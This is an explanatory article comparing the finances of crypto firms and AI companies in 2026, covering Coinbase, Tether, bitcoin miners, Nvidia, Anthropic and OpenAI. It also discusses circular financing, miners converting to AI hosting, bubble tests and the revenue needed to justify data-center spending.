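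Such savers also depend less on any one company than the buyer of a single token depends on that token. Suppose a saver has $50,000 in an index fund and Anthropic makes up 2% of it. If Anthropic's shares halve, the saver loses $500, or 1%. A fall across the whole industry would cost the saver much more. The seven largest technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500 at the end of 2025. If their shares all fell by 30%, an S&P 500 fund would lose about 10%, or $5,000 of the saver's money, even if every other share price stayed the same.

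Gallup estimates that about six in ten American adults own shares, while one in ten used or held crypto in 2025. Gains and losses from AI therefore reach far more households than those from crypto, but very unevenly. The richest tenth of households own close to nine-tenths of all shares by value, according to Federal Reserve data.

Picking individual AI shares has been much riskier. Nvidia's share price rose about elevenfold between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2025. C3.ai, a software company whose stock symbol is AI, lost more than half its value in 2025 alone. Smartbird, the former shoe company, lost nearly all the value it had gained by turning to AI. Nobody has published an estimate for AI shares like the one the BIS made for bitcoin, so the proportion of buyers who have lost money is unknown. People who bought Anthropic at $111.50 made the same mistake as those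 who downloaded a crypto app at the top of the market, but they own part of a business with customers.

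## Which companies earn a profit, and from whom

Shareholders can gain for years from a company that loses money, so a rising share price doesn't show that a business covers its costs. Its accounts are better evidence, and operating profit is often more useful than net income or net loss because it leaves out changes in the value of the company's investments and debts. In both crypto and AI, those changes can be far larger than anything the company earned from customers.

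| Company and latest quarter | Revenue | Operating result | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, July to September 2026 | $1.22 billion | About $62 million profit | Crypto traders, and interest on stablecoin reserves |
| Tether, July to September 2026 | No comparable figure | $1.5 billion profit | Mainly the US government, as interest |
| Nvidia, August to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion profit | Cloud companies and AI firms |
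| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $567 million loss | Mostly businesses |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10.0 billion | About $13.5 billion loss | Businesses, subscribers and some advertisers |

### Coinbase: trading fees and interest

Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, reported net income of $719 million for the third quarter of 2026. Nearly all of it came from a $715 million rise in the value of crypto that Coinbase owns, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Coinbase Q3 2026* (2026). Without such gains, net income was $78 million. FinancialContent's *Coinbase’s (NASDAQ:COIN) Q3 2026 sales beat estimates* (2026) gives an operating margin of 5.1%, which means Coinbase earned about $62 million from running the business. A year earlier the margin was 25.7%, or about $480 million. Over that year, revenue fell by about $650 million, while Coinbase cut its costs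 by only about $240 million.

Coinbase earned $590 million from trading fees, just under half of its revenue. Customers bought and sold $134.5 billion of crypto for immediate delivery, according to 品傳媒's *Coinbase第三季財報淨利7.19億美元 交易收入年減44%股價重挫* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on the company's filing. If all the fees had come from those trades, they would average 44 cents per $100 traded. The true average is lower because Coinbase also earns fees on bets about future prices.

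An exchange's fees depend on how often people trade, and people trade most when prices swing, so a steady rise in bitcoin's price helps the exchange much less than it helps people who hold bitcoin. Bitcoin rose 39% during the quarter, according to AiSeek's *Coinbase posts $719 million Q3 profit, mostly from crypto investment gains* (2026), yet Coinbase's trading fees slipped 1% from the previous quarter and were 44% lower than a year before. Crypto price swings were the smallest in several years.

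Coinbase took in another $307 million from stablecoins. It receives a share of the interest on the reserves behind USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle. Coinbase customers held an average of $22 billion of USDC on the platform, a record. A year earlier, according to the news site Parameter, the average was $15 billion and the income was $355 million. Income fell 14% while balances grew by almost half, probably because interest rates were lower. The balances don't fully explain the income, because Coinbase also earns something on USDC that people keep elsewhere.

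As interest rates rose in the third quarter of 2022, Coinbase's interest income more than tripled from the previous quarter, to $101.8 million. The number of customers making transactions fell from 9 million to 8.5 million over the same period, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase Earnings Disappointment Mitigated by USDC Interest Income*. Coinbase's interest income can therefore grow while customer activity falls.

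### Tether: interest on other people's dollars

Tether issues USDT, the largest stablecoin. When someone pays $1,000 for 1,000 USDT, Tether invests most of the money in short-term US government debt and keeps the interest. At a 4% interest rate, Tether earns about $40 a year on that customer's money. The US government pays the interest, but the customer bears the cost by giving up interest that a savings account or money-market fund might have paid.

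Tether made an operating profit of $1.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $4.5 billion over the first nine months, according to 品傳媒's *Tether第三季淨營業利潤15億美元 超額儲備近倍增至79.5億美元* (2026). It held about $140 billion in cash, short-term deposits and similar assets, most of it tied to US government debt. If interest rates fell by one percentage point, Tether would earn about $1.4 billion less a year, almost a quarter of its profit at the current pace. A fall in the price of bitcoin wouldn't reduce this interest income directly, but it would if people responded by cashing in their USDT.

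The rest of the reserves carry more risk. On 30 September, Tether's assets exceeded its liabilities by $7.95 billion, up from about $4.1 billion three months earlier. Operating profit accounts for only $1.5 billion of that increase. Tether held $8.37 billion of bitcoin, and a 39% rise in the price would have added about $2.3 billion if Tether held the same coins all quarter. Together, the operating profit and the bitcoin gain roughly match the increase, though Tether's $19 billion of gold must also have changed in value.

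The gain had reversed by December, when the price was about $41,400 and the same coins would have been worth $4.1 billion. That drop would have used up more than half of the $7.95 billion cushion in just over two months. Holders' dollars would still have been covered, but an issuer that kept all its reserves in cash and short-term government debt wouldn't have faced this loss.

Tether's quarterly figures come from attestations, in which an accounting firm checks a company's statement of its assets and liabilities on a single date. BDO's attestation for September doesn't show what the reserves looked like in August or how Tether earned its profit. An audit is more thorough because the auditor examines the records behind a full set of accounts. Tether had promised one for years, and in August 2026 it said that the accounting firm KPMG had completed the first (Kharif, 2026, *Crypto firm Tether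 says KPMG completes long-promised audit*). That makes the older accounts more trustworthy, but each new quarter's figures will still rest on an attestation until the next audit.

### Bitcoin miners: the price of new coins

Miners' revenue comes from whoever buys their coins, so it follows bitcoin's price more directly than Coinbase's or Tether's does. Miners share 450 new coins a day, or about 164,000 a year, whatever the price. Those coins would bring in $20.7 billion a year at the October 2025 peak of $126,000 and $6.8 billion at $41,400. Transaction fees from users added only a percent or two in 2025.

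Most of the cost of mining bitcoin is electricity. In 2025 the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that mining used about 138 terawatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $6.9 billion, slightly more than a year's new coins are worth at $41,400 each. Miners with cheaper power or newer machines can still make money, but others have to switch off. When they do, bitcoin's software makes mining easier, and the remaining miners share the same 450 new coins a day. That number will halve again in 2028.

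### Nvidia and the cloud companies

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and operating profit of $77.5 billion. Out of each dollar of sales, about 25 cents went to making the products and 8 cents to research and other running costs, which left 67 cents of operating profit. Nvidia's operating profit was almost three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in their latest quarter.

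Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of Nvidia's sales. The largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of that, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Specialist AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses bought the other $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia has promised its own suppliers $390 billion, up from $279 billion, and would still owe much of that if customers stopped ordering.

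These results come from a press release, and the full filing will be late, according to the report that set off December's fall in AI shares. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), a machine-written news summary, also mentions an SEC investigation into Nvidia's accounting. This evidence is thin and does not show that the figures are wrong, but the figures are less certain than Nvidia's results usually are.

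Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google buy the chips and rent out computing power. They are profitable, but they seldom report their AI results separately. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $45.6 billion on sales of $128.7 billion in 2025, and much of that came from customers running ordinary websites and databases. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft give a clearer view of Microsoft's AI sales. They came to $17.2 billion for computing in 2025, according to *OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), a note from the financial data firm PitchBook. OpenAI's own customers paid it only $13.1 billion that year.

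Cloud companies also spend heavily on data centers. Early in 2026 Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned $175 billion to $185 billion. This spending reduces profit gradually because companies spread the cost over the years they expect the equipment to last. A company that pays $60 billion for chips and expects them to last six years records a cost of $10 billion a year. If the chips are worthless after three years, the real cost was $20 billion a year, and the company overstated its profit by $10 billion each year. The cloud companies' current profits therefore depend partly on their estimates of how long the chips will last.

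### Anthropic: close to breaking even

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, used the company's SEC filing, which has to be accurate because investors can sue over false statements. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Without price cuts and discounts, the higher usage would have brought in about $600 million more.

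Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the amount of text and data the models process, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Before the filing, PitchBook estimated that businesses accounted for 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 customers were each paying over $1 million a year. Payment by use ties revenue closely to how much customers use the product, but it also lets them cut their spending within days instead of waiting for a contract to end.

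Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a $974 million profit in the second, its only profitable quarter out of seven. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion spent on computing power under short-term agreements, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and to $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. If the short-term computing had cost 20% less, the company would have saved $1 billion and made a profit.

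Anthropic also reports an "adjusted" margin of 15%, which leaves out the donation charges and the shares it gives staff as pay. The steps from one figure to the other are:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reported operating loss | −$0.6 billion |
| Donation charges added back | +$2.0 billion |
| Pay in shares added back (implied by the other figures) | +$1.1 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit, 15% of revenue | $2.5 billion |

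The donation program may not cost as much every quarter, but pay in shares is a regular cost of employing people. Existing shareholders bear that cost because each new share reduces their stake in the company. Leaving out only the donation charges gives a profit of about $1.4 billion, which may be the fairest summary of the quarter.

### Why Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion

Most of the difference between the net loss of $23.3 billion and the operating loss of $567 million came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

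Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and may swap the loan for ten shares. At $10 a share, the shares are worth the same as the loan. If the price rises to $30, they are worth $300. Under the accounting rules that apply to such loans, the company then records a debt of $300 and a loss of $200, though it hasn't paid anyone the $200. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears from the accounts.

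Anthropic's reported loss grew as investors valued the company more highly. Over the first nine months of 2026 it recorded a net loss of $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an adjustment for this rise in value, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The operating loss for those months was $1.26 billion, and other items made up the remaining almost $9 billion. The adjustment reflects a real loss to other shareholders, because noteholders got shares cheaply at their expense, but it doesn't show whether customers pay enough to cover Anthropic's costs.

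Coinbase's accounts have the same problem in the opposite direction. A rise in the price of an asset it owned increased its profit for one quarter from $78 million to $719 million, whereas a rise in the value of a liability turned Anthropic's small loss into a very large one.

### $895 billion of promises

By 30 September Anthropic had agreed to spend about $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure. This isn't debt in the usual sense, because Anthropic is promising to buy services it hasn't yet received. The amounts fall due over almost 20 years:

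| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

At the latest quarter's pace, Anthropic would bring in $67.8 billion a year, slightly less than the contract payments due in the first year, and it also has to pay staff and other costs. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit in September and has since raised almost $118 billion by selling shares, so it can cover a shortfall for some time. But from late 2027 the average yearly payment will be well above its current yearly sales pace, so the contracts make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

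Anthropic can leave some of its contracts early, so it may end up paying less than the total. It pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use data centers until May 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm inter.capital. The long-term contracts should also lower Anthropic's computing costs, since the short-term deals pushed it into a loss. A company may have to pay high prices or turn customers away if it signs too few contracts, but if it signs too many, it has to pay for data centers it can't fill.

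### OpenAI: more revenue and bigger losses

OpenAI had an operating loss of almost $21 billion in 2025, based on the revenue and spending Zitron reported, and Rolfes cites the same figure. The company used up only about $8 billion of cash. According to Rolfes, the other $13 billion was largely costs that required no cash payment that year. About $19 billion of the spending went to research.

OpenAI is still a private company, so its later results come from investor documents that journalists have seen. The Information first reported the latest results in November, in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second.

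An easy mistake is to compare that $10.9 billion with the $12.3 billion loss that newspapers reported for the second quarter, which would suggest that losses had fallen. The larger figure includes pay in shares, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* makes clear, and the smaller one doesn't. Pay in shares came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Adding it gives comparable losses:

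| 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss, including pay in shares | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $1.63 |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion | $1.84 |
| Third quarter | $10.0 billion | About $13.5 billion | $1.35 |

The total loss is still growing, but more slowly than revenue. Dina attributes the recovery in revenue to new models, large price cuts and a push to sell AI agents. Price cuts can bring in customers whom the company serves at a loss, so it matters that the loss per dollar of revenue also fell.

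More than half of OpenAI's revenue now comes from businesses, according to its president, Greg Brockman. Subscribers provide most of the rest. Advertising revenue is small so far. In August OpenAI said that its ads were on track to bring in $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). ChatGPT's free users may subscribe later or look at ads, but for now they add to OpenAI's costs, while its main rival sells mostly to businesses.

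OpenAI projected that running its business will use $63 billion of cash in 2027, more than twice as much as in 2026, according to Rolfes. Rolfes estimates that the company won't break even until about 2030, including the cost of training models. OpenAI's projection predates the strong third quarter, so it may now be too pessimistic.

### Run rates and booked revenue

Booked revenue is what a company earned in a period that has ended. For a growing company, it can be far below the run rate. If sales are $1 million in January and rise by $1 million every month, the company books $78 million for the year, but its December run rate is $144 million.

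A run rate can also understate future sales, even when it overstates past sales. Anthropic's did both in January 2026, when it was a little over $9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The company went on to book $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year.

Booked revenue can show whether a run rate is plausible. Anthropic booked $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or $67.8 billion over a year, so the $65 billion run rate it gave investors in August was plausible. OpenAI said it ended September at roughly $50 billion. That implies sales of about $4.2 billion in September, which leaves $5.8 billion of the quarter's revenue for July and August, or $2.9 billion a month. Sales may have risen by more than 40% in a single month, or OpenAI may have based its run rate on a few very good days or weeks at the end of September. The fourth-quarter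 results should show which, since $50 billion a year is $12.5 billion a quarter.

Anthropic and OpenAI also report sales through partners differently. Anthropic reports these sales gross, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, and the cloud company keeps $30. A lab that reports gross revenue records $100 of revenue and $30 of costs, while one that reports net revenue records $70 of revenue. Both are left with $70, but the first looks larger and has a lower profit margin.

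Rolfes illustrates the difference by taking 30% off Anthropic's revenue. The same cut would reduce third-quarter revenue to $11.9 billion, still more than OpenAI's $10.0 billion. A 30% cut is too large, because it assumes that all of Anthropic's customers bought through a partner. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* advised investors to judge Anthropic on net revenue and full costs instead of its run rate.

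### When suppliers fund their own customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Google and Broadcom did this when they bought shares in Anthropic. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in it and Nvidia $30 billion. OpenAI also agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years.

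In a hypothetical example, a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab uses the money to buy $10 billion of chips, which cost $3.3 billion to make and sell. The chip maker reports revenue of $10 billion and an operating profit of $6.7 billion. But it has only received back the cash it invested, so after covering the cost of the chips it has $3.3 billion less cash than before and owns shares in the lab. Those shares may be worth far more than the chips cost if the lab does well, but if the lab fails, the chip maker will in effect have given away chips on which it had already reported a profit.

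OpenAI's payments for computing count toward Microsoft's revenue and operating profit. Microsoft also owns more than a quarter of OpenAI and has had to record a share of OpenAI's losses, which reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Microsoft subtracts this share after calculating operating profit, so its operating profit includes the benefit of having OpenAI as a customer but not the losses from owning part of it.

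Such deals are real sales, since the chips exist, the labs use them, and the investor usually wants the shares. In the wash trades on unregulated crypto exchanges, nothing changed hands. The closer precedent is the telephone boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Lucent lent new phone companies money to buy equipment. Many of those companies failed after 2000, and the equipment makers lost both the loans and the customers.

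The danger to an AI lab's suppliers depends on how much of the lab's costs its customers cover. Anthropic's revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs in the third quarter. OpenAI's covered about 43%, and investors paid for much of the rest. If investors stopped funding it, OpenAI would have to cut its spending sharply, and its suppliers would lose sales. The Next Web points out that Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle depend on OpenAI keeping its promises to them.

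Even these percentages may make the labs look slightly better than they are. Some of their business customers are start-ups that are also spending investors' money, and others own shares in the labs. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the revenue comes from these customers.

Most crypto companies have a different weakness. Coinbase's customers pay with their own money, but many trade in the hope of profiting at other traders' expense, and they tend to leave when excitement about crypto fades. An Anthropic customer that uses Claude to write software has a reason to keep paying even if Anthropic's share price collapses.

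### From mining bitcoin to renting out power

Some bitcoin miners have made money from both cryptocurrency and AI using the same land and grid connections, which can take years to get. This makes it possible to compare the two uses per megawatt.

If mining uses 138 terawatt-hours a year, it draws about 15,750 megawatts on average. Dividing the value of the year's new coins by 15,750 gives the revenue per megawatt. Drawing one megawatt all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, which costs $438,000 at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

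An example from AI is the lease that Cipher, one of the former miners Farran covered, signed in September 2025 with Fluidstack, which supplies computing power to AI firms. The lease covers a site in Texas and is worth about $3 billion over ten years. The site has up to 244 megawatts of power, of which 168 reach the computers and the rest is used mostly for cooling. The tenant in such leases usually pays for the electricity.

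| Use of one megawatt for a year | Revenue | Electricity the owner pays for | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining, bitcoin at $126,000 | $1,310,000 | $438,000 | $870,000 |
| Mining, bitcoin at $83,600 | $870,000 | $438,000 | $430,000 |
| Mining, bitcoin at $41,400 | $430,000 | $438,000 | About zero |
| Cipher's lease to Fluidstack | $1,230,000 | None | $1,230,000 |

The lease brings in less revenue per megawatt than mining did at bitcoin's peak, but it leaves more money after electricity costs at every price in the table. The rent also doesn't change with the price of bitcoin. The mining figures are averages for the whole industry, and a miner with the newest machines would earn more. But mining has probably used more power since the Cambridge estimate, which would lower the average.

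The table leaves out the cost of the buildings, which is much higher for AI hosting than for Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin machines can run in sheds with fans, but AI chips need heavy cooling, backup power and fast network links. If the conversion costs $10 million for each megawatt that reaches the computers, a common rough figure, Cipher's site would cost $1.68 billion. Payments on a ten-year loan at 8% would be about $250 million a year. The rent is $300 million a year, and if maintenance and staff take 15% of it, $255 million is left. Almost all of that would go to the lender for ten years, so the owner's profit would come mainly from what the building earns afterwards, when it may need rebuilding.

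Other miners supply the chips as well. IREN, an Australian company, agreed in November 2025 to provide Microsoft with $9.7 billion of computing power over five years, from data centers that supply about 200 megawatts to the computers. That is about $9.7 million per megawatt each year, but IREN also agreed to buy $5.8 billion of chips and other equipment, which will lose most of their value by the end of the contract. High revenue per megawatt therefore mostly pays for chips that wear out, and Nvidia receives much of it.

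Miners that switch to AI hosting need tenants that can pay for a decade or more. Fluidstack was a young company, so Google guaranteed $1.4 billion of its rent, which helped Cipher borrow the money to build. In return, Google received the right to buy about 5% of Cipher. Cipher's income from the lease will depend on Fluidstack, and on Google if Fluidstack can't pay, rather than on the daily price of bitcoin.

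## Whether prices match what the technology can earn

A company's share price depends on what investors expect customers to pay in future, while its accounts record what customers have already paid. Nvidia's shares could therefore be too expensive despite its huge profit, and Anthropic's could be cheap even though it lost money in six of its last seven quarters.

### The two parts of a price

Economists split the price of an asset into two parts:

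price today = D₁ ÷ (1 + r) + D₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + D₃ ÷ (1 + r)³ + … + B

D₁ is the income that buyers expect from the asset next year, D₂ the income the year after, and so on. Buyers want a yearly return of r, so dividing by (1 + r) once for each year of waiting turns future income into its value today. The sum of these terms is the fundamental value. B is the bubble term, the extra amount that people pay because they expect to resell. B yields no income, so nobody who wants a return of r will pay for it unless they expect it to grow at the rate r. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with logarithms, but the same condition applies.

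The share with $5 of yearly income and a price of $160 has a fundamental value of $100 at a 5% return, so B is $60. People who buy the share must expect B to reach $63 in a year, about $98 in ten years and about $690 in fifty, while the fundamental value stays at $100. If they think the bubble has a one-in-ten chance of bursting each year, it has to grow by almost 17% in every year that it survives (1.05 ÷ 0.9 = 1.167). A bubble that lasts therefore becomes most of the price, and the price rises faster and faster.

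### What bitcoin's services would have to be worth

Bitcoin pays no income, so unless its services count as income, its whole price of about $41,400 is a bubble. Buyers who want 10% a year would then need the price to reach about $45,500 within a year. Bindseil and Schaaf took this view in a 2024 post on the ECB's blog, where they put bitcoin's fair value at zero. Even if they are right, the price need not fall soon, because a bubble can last as long as people expect others to buy.

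Biais, Bisière and colleagues argue in *Equilibrium Bitcoin Pricing* (2022) that bitcoin has a kind of dividend, the benefit of making payments that are difficult or expensive with ordinary money. Their examples are people in Venezuela or Zimbabwe whose banks have stopped working properly, and people sending money across borders. Dollar bills pay no income either, but Biais and colleagues note that dollars have a fundamental value because people can pay taxes with them.

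Bitcoin's dividend depends on its price. Someone who wants to move $1,000 abroad needs $1,000 worth of bitcoin, so each coin can move twice as much money when its price doubles. A company's sales hardly depend on its share price, so investors can use them to judge that price. Bitcoin's price, however, can support itself whether it is high or low. In the researchers' model, the price can even fall to zero for good because everyone comes to expect it, although payments work as well as before.

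Biais and colleagues then compared the model with data on transaction fees, thefts from exchanges, and events that made bitcoin easier or harder to use, such as a shop starting to accept it. Changes in these conditions explained only about 5% of the variance in bitcoin's returns. If the model and the measures are right, most of the rest came from changes in people's beliefs about future prices. The sample covers a short period, and the calibrated benefit from transactions was so large that the researchers call it "maybe implausible".

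There are about 20 million bitcoins, worth roughly $830 billion at $41,400 each. To justify that value at a 10% return, bitcoin would have to provide services worth about $83 billion a year, forever. According to the World Bank, migrants sent about $685 billion to poorer countries in 2024 and paid an average of 6.5% in fees, or about $45 billion. Even if bitcoin carried all of that money for free, the savings would be little more than half of the $83 billion. If the services grew by 5% a year forever, they could start at about $42 billion. Some holders also value bitcoin as insurance against a frozen bank account, and nobody has a good estimate of what that is worth. Bitcoin's fundamental value is probably above zero, since some people use it for payments that banks refuse, but it's hard to find enough such services to justify the price.

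### Looking for explosive prices

Nobody can observe B directly, so researchers look for the acceleration that a lasting bubble would cause. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed the most widely used test, and central banks apply it to house prices, among other things. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) sets out a simplified version:

change in price = α + β × previous price + recent changes + noise

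In an ordinary market β is about zero, because the next price change doesn't depend on how high the price is. If β is above zero, a higher price leads to a larger rise. With a β of 0.02 and nothing else affecting the price, a price of $100 would rise by $2 and a price of $200 by $4. Researchers estimate β over many periods with different start and end dates, so that years of calm don't hide a short bubble. They then check whether the strongest result is larger than chance would produce in simulated prices with no bubble. They often test the price relative to dividends, so that a price rising in step with income isn't mistaken for a bubble.

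Such tests have found bubbles in bitcoin's price more than once. Corbet, Lucey and Yarovaya (2018), in *Datestamping the Bitcoin and Ethereum bubbles*, used an earlier version and concluded that bitcoin was almost certainly in a bubble. They were writing near the peak of December 2017, and a year later the price had fallen by more than 80%. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, found another bubble in bitcoin and ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, from January to June 2021. But bitcoin reached its highest price that year in November, five months after the end date they gave.

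Tests for a bubble in AI shares give different answers depending on the version used. *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) applied the standard test to the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla). Sarkar and Wells allowed for changes in volatility, because a share price that starts to swing more widely can look explosive when it isn't. Chen and colleagues tested only the part of the price that they could not attribute to technological progress.

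| Study | Period | Signs of a bubble | No clear signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | December 2022 to January 2025 | Nasdaq and six of the Magnificent Seven | Apple |
| Sarkar and Wells | 2022 to early 2026 | Alphabet, Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir and the chipmaker TSMC | Nasdaq, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and the chip-equipment maker ASML |
| Chen and colleagues | 2020 to 2025 | Tesla and Apple | Nasdaq |

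In a 2026 follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation*, Basele, Phillips and Shi again find signs of a bubble in most of the seven, concentrated in a few such as Nvidia. They warn that people who own index funds may be less diversified than they assume.

Sarkar and Wells also ran an older test that ignores volatility, and it flagged bubbles in the shares of 11 of their 12 companies, which they consider implausible. Their own method flagged six, but it would also flag about one in ten shares that had no bubble, so one of the six could easily be a false alarm.

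Chen and colleagues raise a more basic objection to bubble tests. When a new technology starts to spread, investors expect dividend growth to speed up for some years and then slow again. A share's fundamental value rises at an accelerating pace as the years of faster growth approach, which looks like a bubble. The researchers simulated thousands of months of share prices with such a technology but no bubble. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one in 93% of simulations when applied to prices and in 100% when applied to the ratio of price to dividends.

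Their adjustment uses measures of productivity, patents and investment in information technology. It leaves signs of a dot-com bubble only from December 1999 to March 2000, whereas Sarkar and Wells date the start of that bubble to April 1995, more than four years earlier.

A bubble can itself cause companies to invest more, and the adjustment would then count some of the bubble as progress. This weakness matters a great deal for AI because critics think spending on data centers is excessive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, so they say only that they found no explosive growth left over after the adjustment, not that AI shares had no bubble. Their data also end before the listings and sell-offs of late 2026.

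A test that finds a bubble doesn't prove that the price is too high or that it will fall. Sarkar and Wells date the end of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024, but its shares rose to about $147 that November, and by March 2026 the company was worth about $4.5 trillion. A test can also find no bubble when a price is too high. If bitcoin's fundamental value were zero, any price above zero would be a bubble, even in a month when the price didn't move.

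### How much revenue the data centers need

AI companies sell a service, so there is another way to check their prices, by working out how much customers would have to pay to justify the investment. Suppose a company spends $1 trillion on equipment that lasts five years, and its investors want 10% a year. The yearly cash it needs is

cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) = $1 trillion × 0.1 ÷ (1 − 1.1⁻⁵) ≈ $264 billion

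where n is the number of years the equipment lasts. In the first year, $100 billion of that is the investors' return and $164 billion repays part of the cost. If the company keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for electricity, staff and so on, it needs sales of about $440 billion a year.

| Life of the equipment | Return investors want | Cash needed per year | Sales needed per year |
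|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 10% | $205 billion | $340 billion |
| 5 years | 10% | $264 billion | $440 billion |
| 5 years | 15% | $298 billion | $500 billion |
| 3 years | 10% | $402 billion | $670 billion |

*Don't Look Up*, an issue of Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, reaches a similar figure by another method. It estimates that $1 trillion of Nvidia's chips would require customers to buy $360 billion to $435 billion of computing a year. Apart from the cloud companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic spend more than $500 million a year on computing, by Zitron's count, and together they might spend about $100 billion in 2026. This leaves out the large amount of computing that Google and Meta use for their own products.

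How long the chips last matters as much as the return. According to calculations in DSHR's Blog (2025), a technology blog, five large technology companies would lose a combined $780 billion in value if their servers lasted only three years, and $1.6 trillion if they lasted only two, assuming the same ratio of share price to profit.

Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, applied the same kind of calculation to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Both are economists, and Jared Bernstein chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers. They estimate that the six companies have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in revenue from it. The companies would need another $2.4 trillion over the next six years to break even, and $3.8 trillion to earn what they earn on their existing businesses.

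The companies also plan to spend far more. Bernstein and Cummings estimate the total for 2026 to 2030 at $5.7 trillion, which would require $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion of revenue within ten years. The $13.1 trillion is about as much as the six companies earned from all their businesses in the past ten years.

A later article, *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026), discusses a comparison of their estimate with several others by Callum Williams of *The Economist*. The estimates agree that AI companies will need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of added yearly revenue by 2030, five to six times the present level. Revenue would have to grow by 50% to 57% a year for four years. These figures imply present revenue of roughly $500 billion, well above what Bernstein and Cummings attribute to their six companies this year, so the comparison must count AI revenue more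 broadly.

In an older and somewhat lower estimate, the consulting firm Bain calculated in September 2025 that AI companies would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short, according to Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025). The finance professor Jessica Wachter and a coauthor used a different measure and found that the large cloud companies' productivity must grow 2.7 times by 2030 for them to break even with a 15% return, according to a secondhand account in Scott's *MIT Warns Hyperscalers Must Nearly Triple Productivity By 2030* (2026).

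The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all start from the companies' spending plans. If the companies cut those plans, they would also need less revenue. The cuts would help the cloud companies' investors but badly hurt Nvidia's.

### The case that the revenue will come

Forecasts of AI revenue have been too low before. The bank Citi expected it to grow by nearly 80% a year, from $43 billion in 2025 to $780 billion in 2030, which implies about $77 billion for 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $56 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and they will finish the year at about $83 billion even if neither grows in the fourth quarter. Even so, revenue in 2030 would have to be more than three times Citi's forecast to reach the $2.4 trillion.

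Warren and Gildea (2026) offer the best evidence for optimism in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*. They write for Exponential View, a newsletter that also sells research to AI investors. They estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. Past busts happened after companies built ahead of paying customers, which AI companies haven't done so far.

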